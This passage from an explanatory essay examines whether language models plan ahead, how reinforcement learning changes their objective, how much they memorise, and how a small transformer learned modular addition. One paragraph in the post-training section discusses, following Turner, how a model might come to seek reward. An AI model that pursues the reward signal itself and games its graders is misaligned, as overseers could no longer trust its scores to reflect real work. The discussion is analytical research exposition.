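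Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this matters. They distinguished "pre-caching", in which a network computes something for later that doesn't help with the current token, from "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help with the current token also happen to be useful later. To compare the two, they trained some networks "myopically", deleting every gradient term that connects an earlier position to a later loss. A myopic network can still read earlier activations, but training doesn't adjust those activations to help later positions.

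The first experiment used a task that favours pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number x and a switch that determines the correct output. Usually the output is x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network has difficulty computing all ten sines at the position where the sum is needed. It can much more easily compute one sine at each position and add them up later.

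The normally trained networks did this. After the first layer, a probe could read the sine of the current number, which has no use at the current position. With p at 0.01, the network computed each sine even though there was about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions would need it. Its loss, divided by p, was 0.096. The same measure was 1.10 for the myopic network, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

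The difference was far smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The normally trained network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the normal network gave the actual next token about 13% more probability on a geometric average. A network that could use only the current token reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

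The gap grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from normally trained checkpoints, so part of the gap may reflect how well a short run of myopic training can undo earlier training. The 2024 results are not measurements of today's much larger models.

More recent work also suggests that information about later tokens in a model's activations is not always a sign of planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* trained a linear map on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied less on features associated with pre-caching than on features that directly help predict the next token. The paper takes this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation.

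How much a model's activations reveal about later tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the activations of models trained on text from a formal grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, the activations carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead, even when the models were trained only on next-token loss. These results show only what the activations contain, and an intervention would be needed to show that the models use that information.

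### Planning a rhyme

The best-known intervention of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic researchers studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write that second line by choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing a likely last word first and writing towards it. To find out which, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that represents the MLPs' computation using 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret. They used it to trace which features had contributed to "rabbit", then tested the resulting hypothesis by intervening in the original model.

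The researchers traced this back to the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected one for "green", the probability of a different final word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. At the newline, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In another poem, injecting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the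 time.

That is good causal evidence that this model can write towards a word several tokens away, but weaker evidence about how often it does so unaided, since the 70% figure comes from tests in which researchers planted the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The replacement model may have failed to capture these features in the other poems, or the original model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their chosen cases as a biased sample.

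The result is also consistent with next-token training. People who write rhyming poems often choose words with the rhyme in mind, so a guess about the rhyme helps to predict the middle of the line. A network trained only to predict such text could therefore benefit from representing the ending early. If Haiku pursues anything in this example, it is a line that ends in "rabbit". Nothing in the experiment suggests that Haiku represents the loss. The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training produced the mechanism, because Haiku had been through post-training as well as next-token training.

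### Rhyme planning in other models

Several researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study.

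They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue with "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of cases that called for it, and removing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. This is planning by their definition, though only over a distance of one word.

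Couplets gave a different result. The largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, but the researchers found little sign of backward planning. The models typically began the second line without much preparation and, near its end, used attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first.

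*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a way to check for backward planning by removing the last word of a finished line and asking the model to fill it in without the earlier line it had to rhyme with. If the line already leads to "trick", as "And stood for years, enduring every" might, the model should often restore a word with the right sound. In a related test, Hanna and Ameisen found that a model steered towards a new rhyme completed the original lines as well as it completed lines written for that rhyme. The changes in the new lines had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

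Ma and Rui (2026, *Where's the Plan?*) studied the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could use probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and the predictions were better in larger models. But swapping those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes depended on them. In that model, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the first line's rhyme word to the line boundary around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word throughout the next line. A study using only probes would have reported planning in many more models.

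*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct challenge to generalising from Haiku. It tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the newline usually made that word the first of the next line without changing the rhyme. Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, so this test could have missed a plan stored in other features. To avoid that problem, Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire residual stream with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

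Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, which seems right given how small the models are. The findings are consistent with planning becoming more common as models get larger, but only one of the open models in these studies relied on the newline as Haiku did. The evidence doesn't show that language models in general plan their lines in advance.

### How post-training changes the objective

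So far the training objective has been next-token loss. Reinforcement learning in post-training replaces it. The model writes a whole response y to a prompt x, and a program gives that response a score, or reward, r(x, y). The score may come from a network trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. A common form of the objective, which training pushes up, is

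J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and E is an average over prompts x and over responses y that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over those responses. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, and developers can set it to zero to remove the penalty.

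If training reached the exact maximum of this objective, the new probabilities would be

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a starting model gives a common wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the right answer rises to about 65%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%.

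A base model's 20% estimates how often text like the prompt continues that way. The post-trained model's 65% is a compromise between what the starting model would have written and what scores well, and does not estimate any frequency. Individual token probabilities are also affected. At the maximum of the training objective, the probability of an opening word depends partly on how well responses that begin with it tend to score. A post-trained model still outputs a distribution over the next token, but it is misleading to call this a prediction without saying what it predicts.

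Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Diversity or Precision?* that the next-token update can be rewritten as reinforcement learning in which every token is a complete episode. The token in the training text gets a reward of one divided by the probability the model currently gives it, and every other token gets zero.

The important difference is how far credit extends. Under teacher forcing, a poor prediction never affects the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, and an early choice gets credit or blame for the final score. If the model writes "a" when it needs "an", it must continue from that error. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may therefore put models under more pressure to plan.

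Post-training doesn't by definition make a model a reward optimiser, for the reasons Turner gives. But he writes that he had not yet analysed what happens when the agent begins as a pretrained language model. He also describes how an agent could come to seek reward. If it already chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, reward strengthens that motive. This is easier to imagine in a language model, because its training text includes descriptions of rewards, tests and graders.

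### New mechanisms or stronger old ones

Reinforcement learning might build new mechanisms in a model or only make it use existing ones more often. The formula for the ideal result supports the second view, because it multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. In practice, training also can't reinforce responses that the model never produces. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that the first stage of training therefore limits what reinforcement learning can explore.

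Their experiments give this some support. They altered the next-token objective so that some models concentrated their probability on fewer tokens and others spread it more widely, then trained them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The more concentrated models did better at both model sizes for which they report a consistent trend, although a wider spread might be expected to help by giving the model more to try. So the starting distribution affects the outcome, though this doesn't show that the reinforcement learning added nothing.

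A large rise in scores does not by itself show a new ability either. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate per attempt to 70%, it may only have made a rare method common. Researchers therefore also report the chance of at least one success in many attempts, known as pass@k, as a rough upper bound on what a model can do.

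Reinforcement learning can arguably produce something new because long solutions combine many steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution in about 36% of attempts. Training would then have made a practically unreachable solution achievable, even though the base model could already do each step. Wu, Wang and colleagues themselves describe reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as moving models from merely mimicking human data to actively searching for good reasoning paths. That describes what the models write, and a written search could still come from mechanisms that the base model already had.

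We can't tell from scores which account is right, because a model can improve either by using an old circuit more reliably or by acquiring a new one. We would have to compare the circuits in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. On either account, post-training starts from whatever pretraining left in the parameters, and a sceptic may suspect that this is mostly a store of training examples.

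## Do trained networks store and interpolate their training examples?

"Curve fitting" describes training accurately, but people also apply the phrase to finished networks. Some, though not Judea Pearl, mean that a network looks up stored examples, or blends the answers to the examples most like its input.

### Pearl's argument about causes

In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl said that deep learning's impressive achievements "amount to just fitting a curve to data". He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His complaint was that these systems learn only associations, such as that fever often accompanies malaria, and not that malaria causes fever. A machine limited to associations can't work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, which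 Pearl calls a mathematical fact.

One of his examples is a barometer, which falls because a storm is coming. Suppose somebody keeps a record for 100 days, 30 of them stormy. The barometer fell before 27 of the storms and on 7 of the other 70 days, so a storm followed 79% of the falls. The theory that the coming storm makes the barometer fall can fit this record exactly, and so can the theory that the falling barometer brings the storm. But if somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 30% on the first theory and rises to 79% on the second. Recording more days in the same way can't settle which theory is right.

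This is a limit on what a certain kind of data can establish. It applies equally to a table of past days, a formula and a simulation of the atmosphere if the record is the only evidence for each, so we can't use it to determine which of these a network has learned. The bracket table, the counter and the stack are all curve fitters in Pearl's sense, because each captures only which symbols tend to follow which.

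One reply to Pearl is that a passive learner can still benefit from other people's experiments. Text includes reports of drug trials, repairs and failed recipes. A report that someone pushed the barometer's needle down and the weather stayed fine is evidence against the second theory. Reinforcement learning isn't passive, since training depends on how the model's own responses score. Neither point shows that a language model works out the effects of new interventions, because it might only repeat the reports. But Pearl's mathematical fact doesn't rule out that it does.

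In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) describes the opposing view that ideas such as cause and effect will emerge from data if a learner needs them, as they presumably did in evolution. He accepts that this may be a valid model of evolution, but thinks it is too slow a strategy for research and wants people to supply machines with causal models. He also writes that equating the content of human knowledge with its origin in sense data is a mistake, because the format in which a mind or computer stores knowledge matters as much. The same caution applies to a language model whose knowledge came from text.

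### Too many inputs for a table

The lookup claim, unlike Pearl's, is about what happens inside the network. In the strongest version of this claim, a network would resemble Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine, which stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and finds one that begins like the conversation so far. Block used the machine to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because how a system produces that behaviour also matters.

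A lookup table with an entry for every possible input would be too large to build. With a small vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, there are 2,048⁶⁴, or about 10²¹², strings of just 64 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only four tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ sensible strings. Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021) puts the largest networks of the time at a little over 10¹² parameters. A network that responds sensibly to most of these strings can't have a separate entry for each one, so it must use the same parameters for many different inputs.

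That rules out a complete table. A network could still store only its training examples and handle every other input by blending them, so it also matters how many examples a network can store.

### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that networks can memorise comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so no pattern connected the pictures to their labels. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but scored 9.8% on new ones, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network scored 100% on the training pictures and 85.8% on new ones. In a larger experiment with pictures in 1,000 categories, a network fitted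 95% of a million random labels.

Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a general pattern or memorised its training examples. The result also undermined a standard explanation of why models do well on new data, which is that they are too simple to fit arbitrary data and so can only fit real patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle that these networks generalise well even though the functions available to them are not simple.

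Networks can learn patterns even when they are able to memorise every example. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks must have used the pattern that remained in the other labels while memorising the random ones. A network can learn something about the pictures even when all the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network on random labels first sometimes helped it learn from new pictures, though it could also hurt, because the later layers had become specialised.

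Mathematicians often call any exact fit to the training data "interpolation", and Belkin uses the word this way. Both networks with perfect training accuracy interpolate in this sense. The word can also mean blending the answers to similar examples, which a network that fits its data exactly may or may not do.

### Measuring memorisation in language models

Measuring how much a language model has memorised requires separating memory from general skill. If a model correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =", it may have stored the answer or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. A passage that a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode using that model. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with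 the model under study, the model under study has 40 bits of information about that particular passage, which the researchers call unintended memorisation. If the reference model predicts the passage just as well, unintended memorisation is zero.

The researchers first trained small transformers on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. As they added strings, the total amount a network memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

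At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if general knowledge of language reduced what had to be stored to one bit per token, the model would have room for only about one token in 500. This is a large extrapolation, since the networks trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the whole training text to fit.

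Estimates of capacity vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, some of them based on stored facts rather than random strings. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in a different family of small transformers.

With real text, Morris and colleagues found that networks memorised individual passages until they neared their capacity. As the training set grew further, they memorised less of it and became better at predicting new text. The researchers also tested whether the networks could reproduce the second half of a 64-token passage exactly when given the first half. Networks trained on very small sets could do this for every training passage. Those trained on the largest sets succeeded no more often on training passages than on unseen ones, which suggests that they were completing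 predictable text rather than recalling it.

A network can also keep some trace of a passage it cannot reproduce. In some cases, the researchers could tell quite reliably from the loss whether a passage had been in the training set, although the network could not complete any passages. They fitted a formula for how this detection gets harder as the training set grows, and it predicted the results fairly well for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula implies that detection is no better than chance for an average passage when a model is trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as most large models now are.

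This describes the average passage. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, but ordinary training text can contain the same poem or software licence thousands of times. A large model can store many such passages word for word and still store only a tiny share of its training text.

Networks do not always fill up with memorised examples before they begin to generalise. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Some of the smaller networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, yet they became accurate on new problems as soon as they did on the training problems. To explain this, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to learn the rule and how long they took to memorise the same quantity of random answers. Small networks learned the rule faster than they memorised.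 Above a certain size, memorising became faster, and from roughly that size upward, networks memorised first and generalised later. Whether a network memorises therefore depends on how quickly training can find each solution, as well as on the network's capacity.

### Domingos's theorem

A network that has no room for its training examples might still answer by comparing new inputs with them. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers a mathematical argument that all networks do this. A kernel machine is a program that stores training examples and answers a new input x by adding them up:

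f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x is to training example i, aᵢ is that example's weight, and b is a constant. With a suitable kernel, this is interpolation in the blending sense.

The derivation starts from a single step of gradient descent. Let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output for x changes with each parameter. Let Lᵢ′ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output for example i, which for squared error is proportional to how far that output is above the right answer. By the chain rule, a step of size ε changes the parameters by

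Δw = −ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ)

For a small step, the output for any input x then changes by approximately ∇f(x) · Δw, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Putting the first expression into the second gives

Δf(x) = −ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ [∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)]

The quantity in square brackets, called the tangent kernel, measures how similar example i is to x. It is large when parameter changes that raise the output for example i also raise the output for x. Each example therefore changes the output for x by an amount that depends on this similarity and on the network's current error on that example.

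The last stage is to add up the changes from every step. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the finished network's output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ)

Here f₀ is the untrained network and K is the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over training. The weight aᵢ(x) is the average of −Lᵢ′ over training, weighted by how similar x and example i were at each moment.

The straight line fitted earlier to three points is simple enough to check by hand. For y = ax + b, the two rates are x and 1, so the tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is xx′ + 1. After the first training step, the line predicted 16.0 at x = 10. The first point contributed 1.47 of this, the second 4.20 and the third 10.33. The third point contributed most because its error was largest and its input was closest to 10.

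Domingos concludes that a network's parameters are a superposition of its training examples, and that running the network on an input amounts to matching the input against all of them at once. He thinks this helps explain why networks often seem to replay training examples and why they can fail as inputs move away from the training data. He also thinks the result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations.

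### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem equates a network's outputs with a sum over training examples, but the finished network doesn't compute that sum. To do so, it would need the training examples and a record of its parameters throughout training, and it has neither. Similarly, a bank balance equals the sum of all past deposits and withdrawals, but the bank can report it without going through them again.

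The fitted line shows how much the two descriptions can differ. To make a prediction at x = 10, the line multiplies 10 by 1.5 and adds a third, giving about 15.3. Because small errors remain after the line has settled, each further training step adds 0.12 to the first point's contribution to this prediction, subtracts 0.47 from the second's and adds 0.34 to the third's. These changes cancel out, so the prediction stays the same while the individual contributions grow without limit. An explanation based on those contributions would therefore depend on how long training continued after the line settled, even though the line still does the same simple calculation.

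A standard kernel machine gives each example one weight for all new inputs, but in Domingos's formula the weights depend on the input, as he acknowledges. Suppose the network's output for an example was too low by 4 early in training and by 1 later. The example would then get a weight of 4 for a new input that resembled it only in the early period, and a weight of 1 for a new input that resembled it only in the later period. For the line, the similarity between two inputs never changes during training, so each example has the same weight for every new input.

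Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, say that these input-dependent weights are hard to interpret. They point out that the rate at which the network's output changes at a given moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the accumulated result of a long series of different kernel machines. They also prove a version of the theorem for ordinary, finite training steps, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. Domingos left open whether the theorem extends to variants of gradient descent, including most of those used to train large language models.

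They don't dismiss the theorem, however. In simple cases, they found the kernel helped explain a network's predictions. They also trained networks to recover a shape from its boundary. On this harder task, the networks failed on shapes too different from the training examples, as Domingos's account would suggest. This is evidence about how some networks behave, but a network can fail on unfamiliar inputs without comparing them with stored examples.

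The main problem with Domingos's conclusion is that training shapes the kernel. He argues that a network relies on predefined features, namely the rates of change of a predefined function. The function's form is fixed in advance, but its rates of change depend on the parameters, which training changes. Two networks with the same design can therefore end up with different measures of similarity if they learn from different data. Inputs that count as similar also needn't look alike. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be close by this measure even when they are far apart on the graph.

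A network that learned to track bracket depth might therefore treat "()(" and "(()" as similar because both have a depth of one. Domingos's formula would apply to that network, and his conclusion that it matches inputs to examples would be true in a sense. But the interesting part of the algorithm would be in the similarity measure, and the formula doesn't describe that part.

### Lazy and rich learning

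In some networks, though, the similarity measure hardly changes during training. Researchers call this lazy learning. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines it as learning without changing internal features, and contrasts it with rich learning, in which a network acquires features relevant to its task.

It may seem odd that a network can learn anything without changing its features. One way to make it happen is to multiply the network's output by a large number. Tiny changes to many parameters are then enough to fit the data, and the activations stay close to what they were before training. The network behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation:

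f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (w − w₀) · ∇f₀(x)

Here w₀ stands for the starting parameters. The rates in ∇f₀ don't change, so the tangent kernel is fixed before training begins, and the weights in Domingos's formula no longer depend on the new input. A lazy network is therefore close to an ordinary kernel machine, apart from its initial output. It blends training answers using a similarity measure that depends on the network's design and random starting values, not on the data.

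*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) compares lazy and rich learning on a task that resembles a test of abstract thought. A small network receives two symbols, each a list of random numbers, and has to classify them as same or different. It is trained on pairs made from a limited set of symbols and tested on new symbols, so remembering which training pairs matched doesn't help.

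Tong and Pehlevan first worked out by hand how a network could do this with four hidden units. In effect, two units compute the size of the sum of all the numbers in both symbols, and the other two compute the size of the difference between the symbols' totals. The output is the first quantity minus a large multiple of the second. With a multiple of ten, two symbols that each total 3 give 6 − 10 × 0 = 6, and the positive sign means "same". Totals of 3 and 1 give 4 − 10 × 2 = −16, which means "different". The rule correctly classifies every matching pair and, with this multiple, about 94% of the others, whether or not the network has seen the symbols before.

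The researchers then trained networks of the same design, varying only a setting that controls how rich the learning is. In the rich networks, training produced the parameter structure expected from the hand-built solution, with some units adding the two symbols together and others subtracting one from the other. For these networks, the theory predicted about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, however long the lists of numbers were, and simulations agreed closely. This structure did not appear in the lazy networks, which could still learn the task from statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs but needed many more symbols. The theory gives a limit that grows with the square of the length of the lists, so doubling the length could quadruple the number of symbols needed.

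Tong and Pehlevan repeated the comparison with images. The networks had to match random black-and-white patterns, then five-square shapes that might be rotated, then photographs of things in the same category. Richer learning generally helped, but the richest network did worst on the photographs. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted because there were few training images for such a difficult task.

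These networks are small, but the experiment is a clear case where the fixed-similarity account fails. Five training symbols cover almost none of the possible inputs, and blending so few examples according to the network's initial similarity measure works poorly. The rich network succeeds because training changed how it compares inputs.

### Learned features can be useless

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) found that networks do not usually generalise better when their features change more. The researchers measured the usefulness of a network's learned features by how much lower its error on new data was than that of the corresponding lazy kernel machine. On a family of artificial functions, the networks beat the kernel machines by orders of magnitude once they had about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs,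 the two performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

The researchers then measured in several ways how much features change during training, and compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Only the first group could learn anything that would help with new data, but most of the measures did not reliably distinguish the two groups. One measure seemed to separate them on the artificial functions, but the difference vanished when the researchers rescaled the networks' outputs, even though rescaling hardly affected the networks' errors on new data.

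A network may therefore change its features a great deal just to memorise a list, and it may generalise well with little change if its initial features suit the task. Tong and Pehlevan's result is compatible with this, because the particular features that rich learning produced helped on the same-different task. Showing that a network's features changed isn't enough to show that it has learned something general.

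The lazy and rich labels are rough. Chou and colleagues found several kinds of feature learning within what others call rich. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that although each unit's activation barely changes during training in very wide networks, the combined change across all the units in the last hidden layer doesn't vanish. Networks labelled lazy may therefore still adjust their internal representations somewhat.

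### Which versions of the claim survive

Trained networks can retrieve stored answers. An image network trained on random labels does little else, and a language model can recite text that appeared often enough in training. But retrieval doesn't explain what large language models do in general, because they don't have enough capacity to store all their training text.

The claim that networks blend examples is plausible for lazy networks, where the similarity measure is fixed in advance. With a fixed measure, the claim makes testable predictions, and the rich networks in the same-different experiment did not behave as it predicts. If the measure can be anything that training produces, the claim covers nearly every network and is compatible with counting, using a stack or planning a rhyme, so it gives no reason to think that a network does none of these things.

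None of this evidence refutes a more moderate version, in which a language model might store a very large number of short fragments, typical continuations and rough rules, and combine them without any more general method. Such a model would need far less storage than a copy of the training text, and it could respond to prompts that nobody had written before. This possibility is easiest to test in a small network trained on a task with so few possible inputs that researchers can check every one.

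## What did a small network learn when trained on modular addition?

In arithmetic modulo 7, numbers wrap around after 6, so 3 + 5 is 1, the remainder after dividing 8 by 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The task has 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), so they could check the network's answer to each.

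The network received three tokens, such as "3 5 =", and training raised the probability it gave to the right answer. It had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. The training set was a random 30% of the questions, about 3,800, and each training step used all of them. The network soon answered every training question correctly but still did badly on the other 70%. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, or epochs, its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100%, although one would normally expect little to change so late in training. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking, in 2022.

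The network had enough space to memorise every answer, so it didn't stop memorising for lack of space. It had about 227,000 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in other small transformers, it could store about 800,000 bits, and the answers to all 12,769 questions take up only about 87,000. The network also learned more than that order doesn't matter. For about 30% of the test questions, the training set contained the same two numbers in reverse order, so a network that had memorised the training answers and ignored order would have got only about 30% of the test questions right.

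### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its parameters and activations. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the total.

Modulo 7, for example, the method would space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. That puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the angle of 1. Dropping the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 7 from 3 + 5, which also gives 1.

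The network holds each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It can add angles in this form by using two rules from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434. For 5, they are −0.223 and −0.975. The first rule gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees.

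The score for a possible answer c, whose angle is C, comes from a similar rule:

score(c) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

On this circle, the answers next to the right one still score 0.62. The network increases the gap by using several circles at once. On a second circle, each step could be twice as long, or 102.9 degrees. The scores for 3 + 5 are then:

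| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Second circle | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Both circles give the right answer a score of 1, but their highest-scoring wrong answers are different. Adding their scores raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

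With 113 numbers, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one on a single circle. On a circle with frequency k, each step is k × 360/113 degrees. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two circles together rule it out.

Each part of the transformer does a piece of this calculation. The table that turns tokens into vectors supplies the sines and cosines. Attention and the MLP produce products such as cos A cos B. An attention head can help produce them because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and here both depend on the input numbers. The last step uses stored sines and cosines for the possible answers.

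### Evidence for the method

Nanda and colleagues found this structure using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A table of vectors for 113 numbers could contain 56 frequencies. The trained network's table contained only six to any significant degree, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.

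The network's outputs also fit this account. The network computes about 1.4 million scores in total, one for each possible answer to each question. A sum of five cosines, with one adjustable weight for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in those scores. Replacing the network's scores with this sum reduced the loss on test questions by about 80%.

A good fit doesn't show that the network uses the five frequencies, so the researchers tested this by removing them from the scores. Performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly, which suggests that what the trigonometric account leaves out was slightly harmful. Four more networks with different random starting values each had three or four key frequencies. These frequencies differed between networks, but the networks depended on them in the same way.

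In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) confirmed on a larger scale that the networks depend on particular frequencies. They trained 100 networks on addition and related tasks modulo 113. Removing the frequencies they had identified cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network.

The finished network still contains some lookup. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider family of tasks and described the vectors for individual inputs and outputs as memorised lookup tables. The addition network likewise stores the cosine of 3's angle during training instead of calculating it each time. But these tables have one entry for each of the 113 numbers, whereas a table of answers would need one for each of the 12,769 pairs.

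### From memorised answers to a rule

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much the network had relied on them at each point in training. One measure, the excluded loss, is the loss on the training questions after removing the key frequencies from the scores. Removing these five frequencies should badly damage the trigonometric method but hardly affect memorised answers, which should be spread over many frequencies.

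In the first of three phases of training, up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training examples. The ordinary training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was getting its answers right without the key frequencies.

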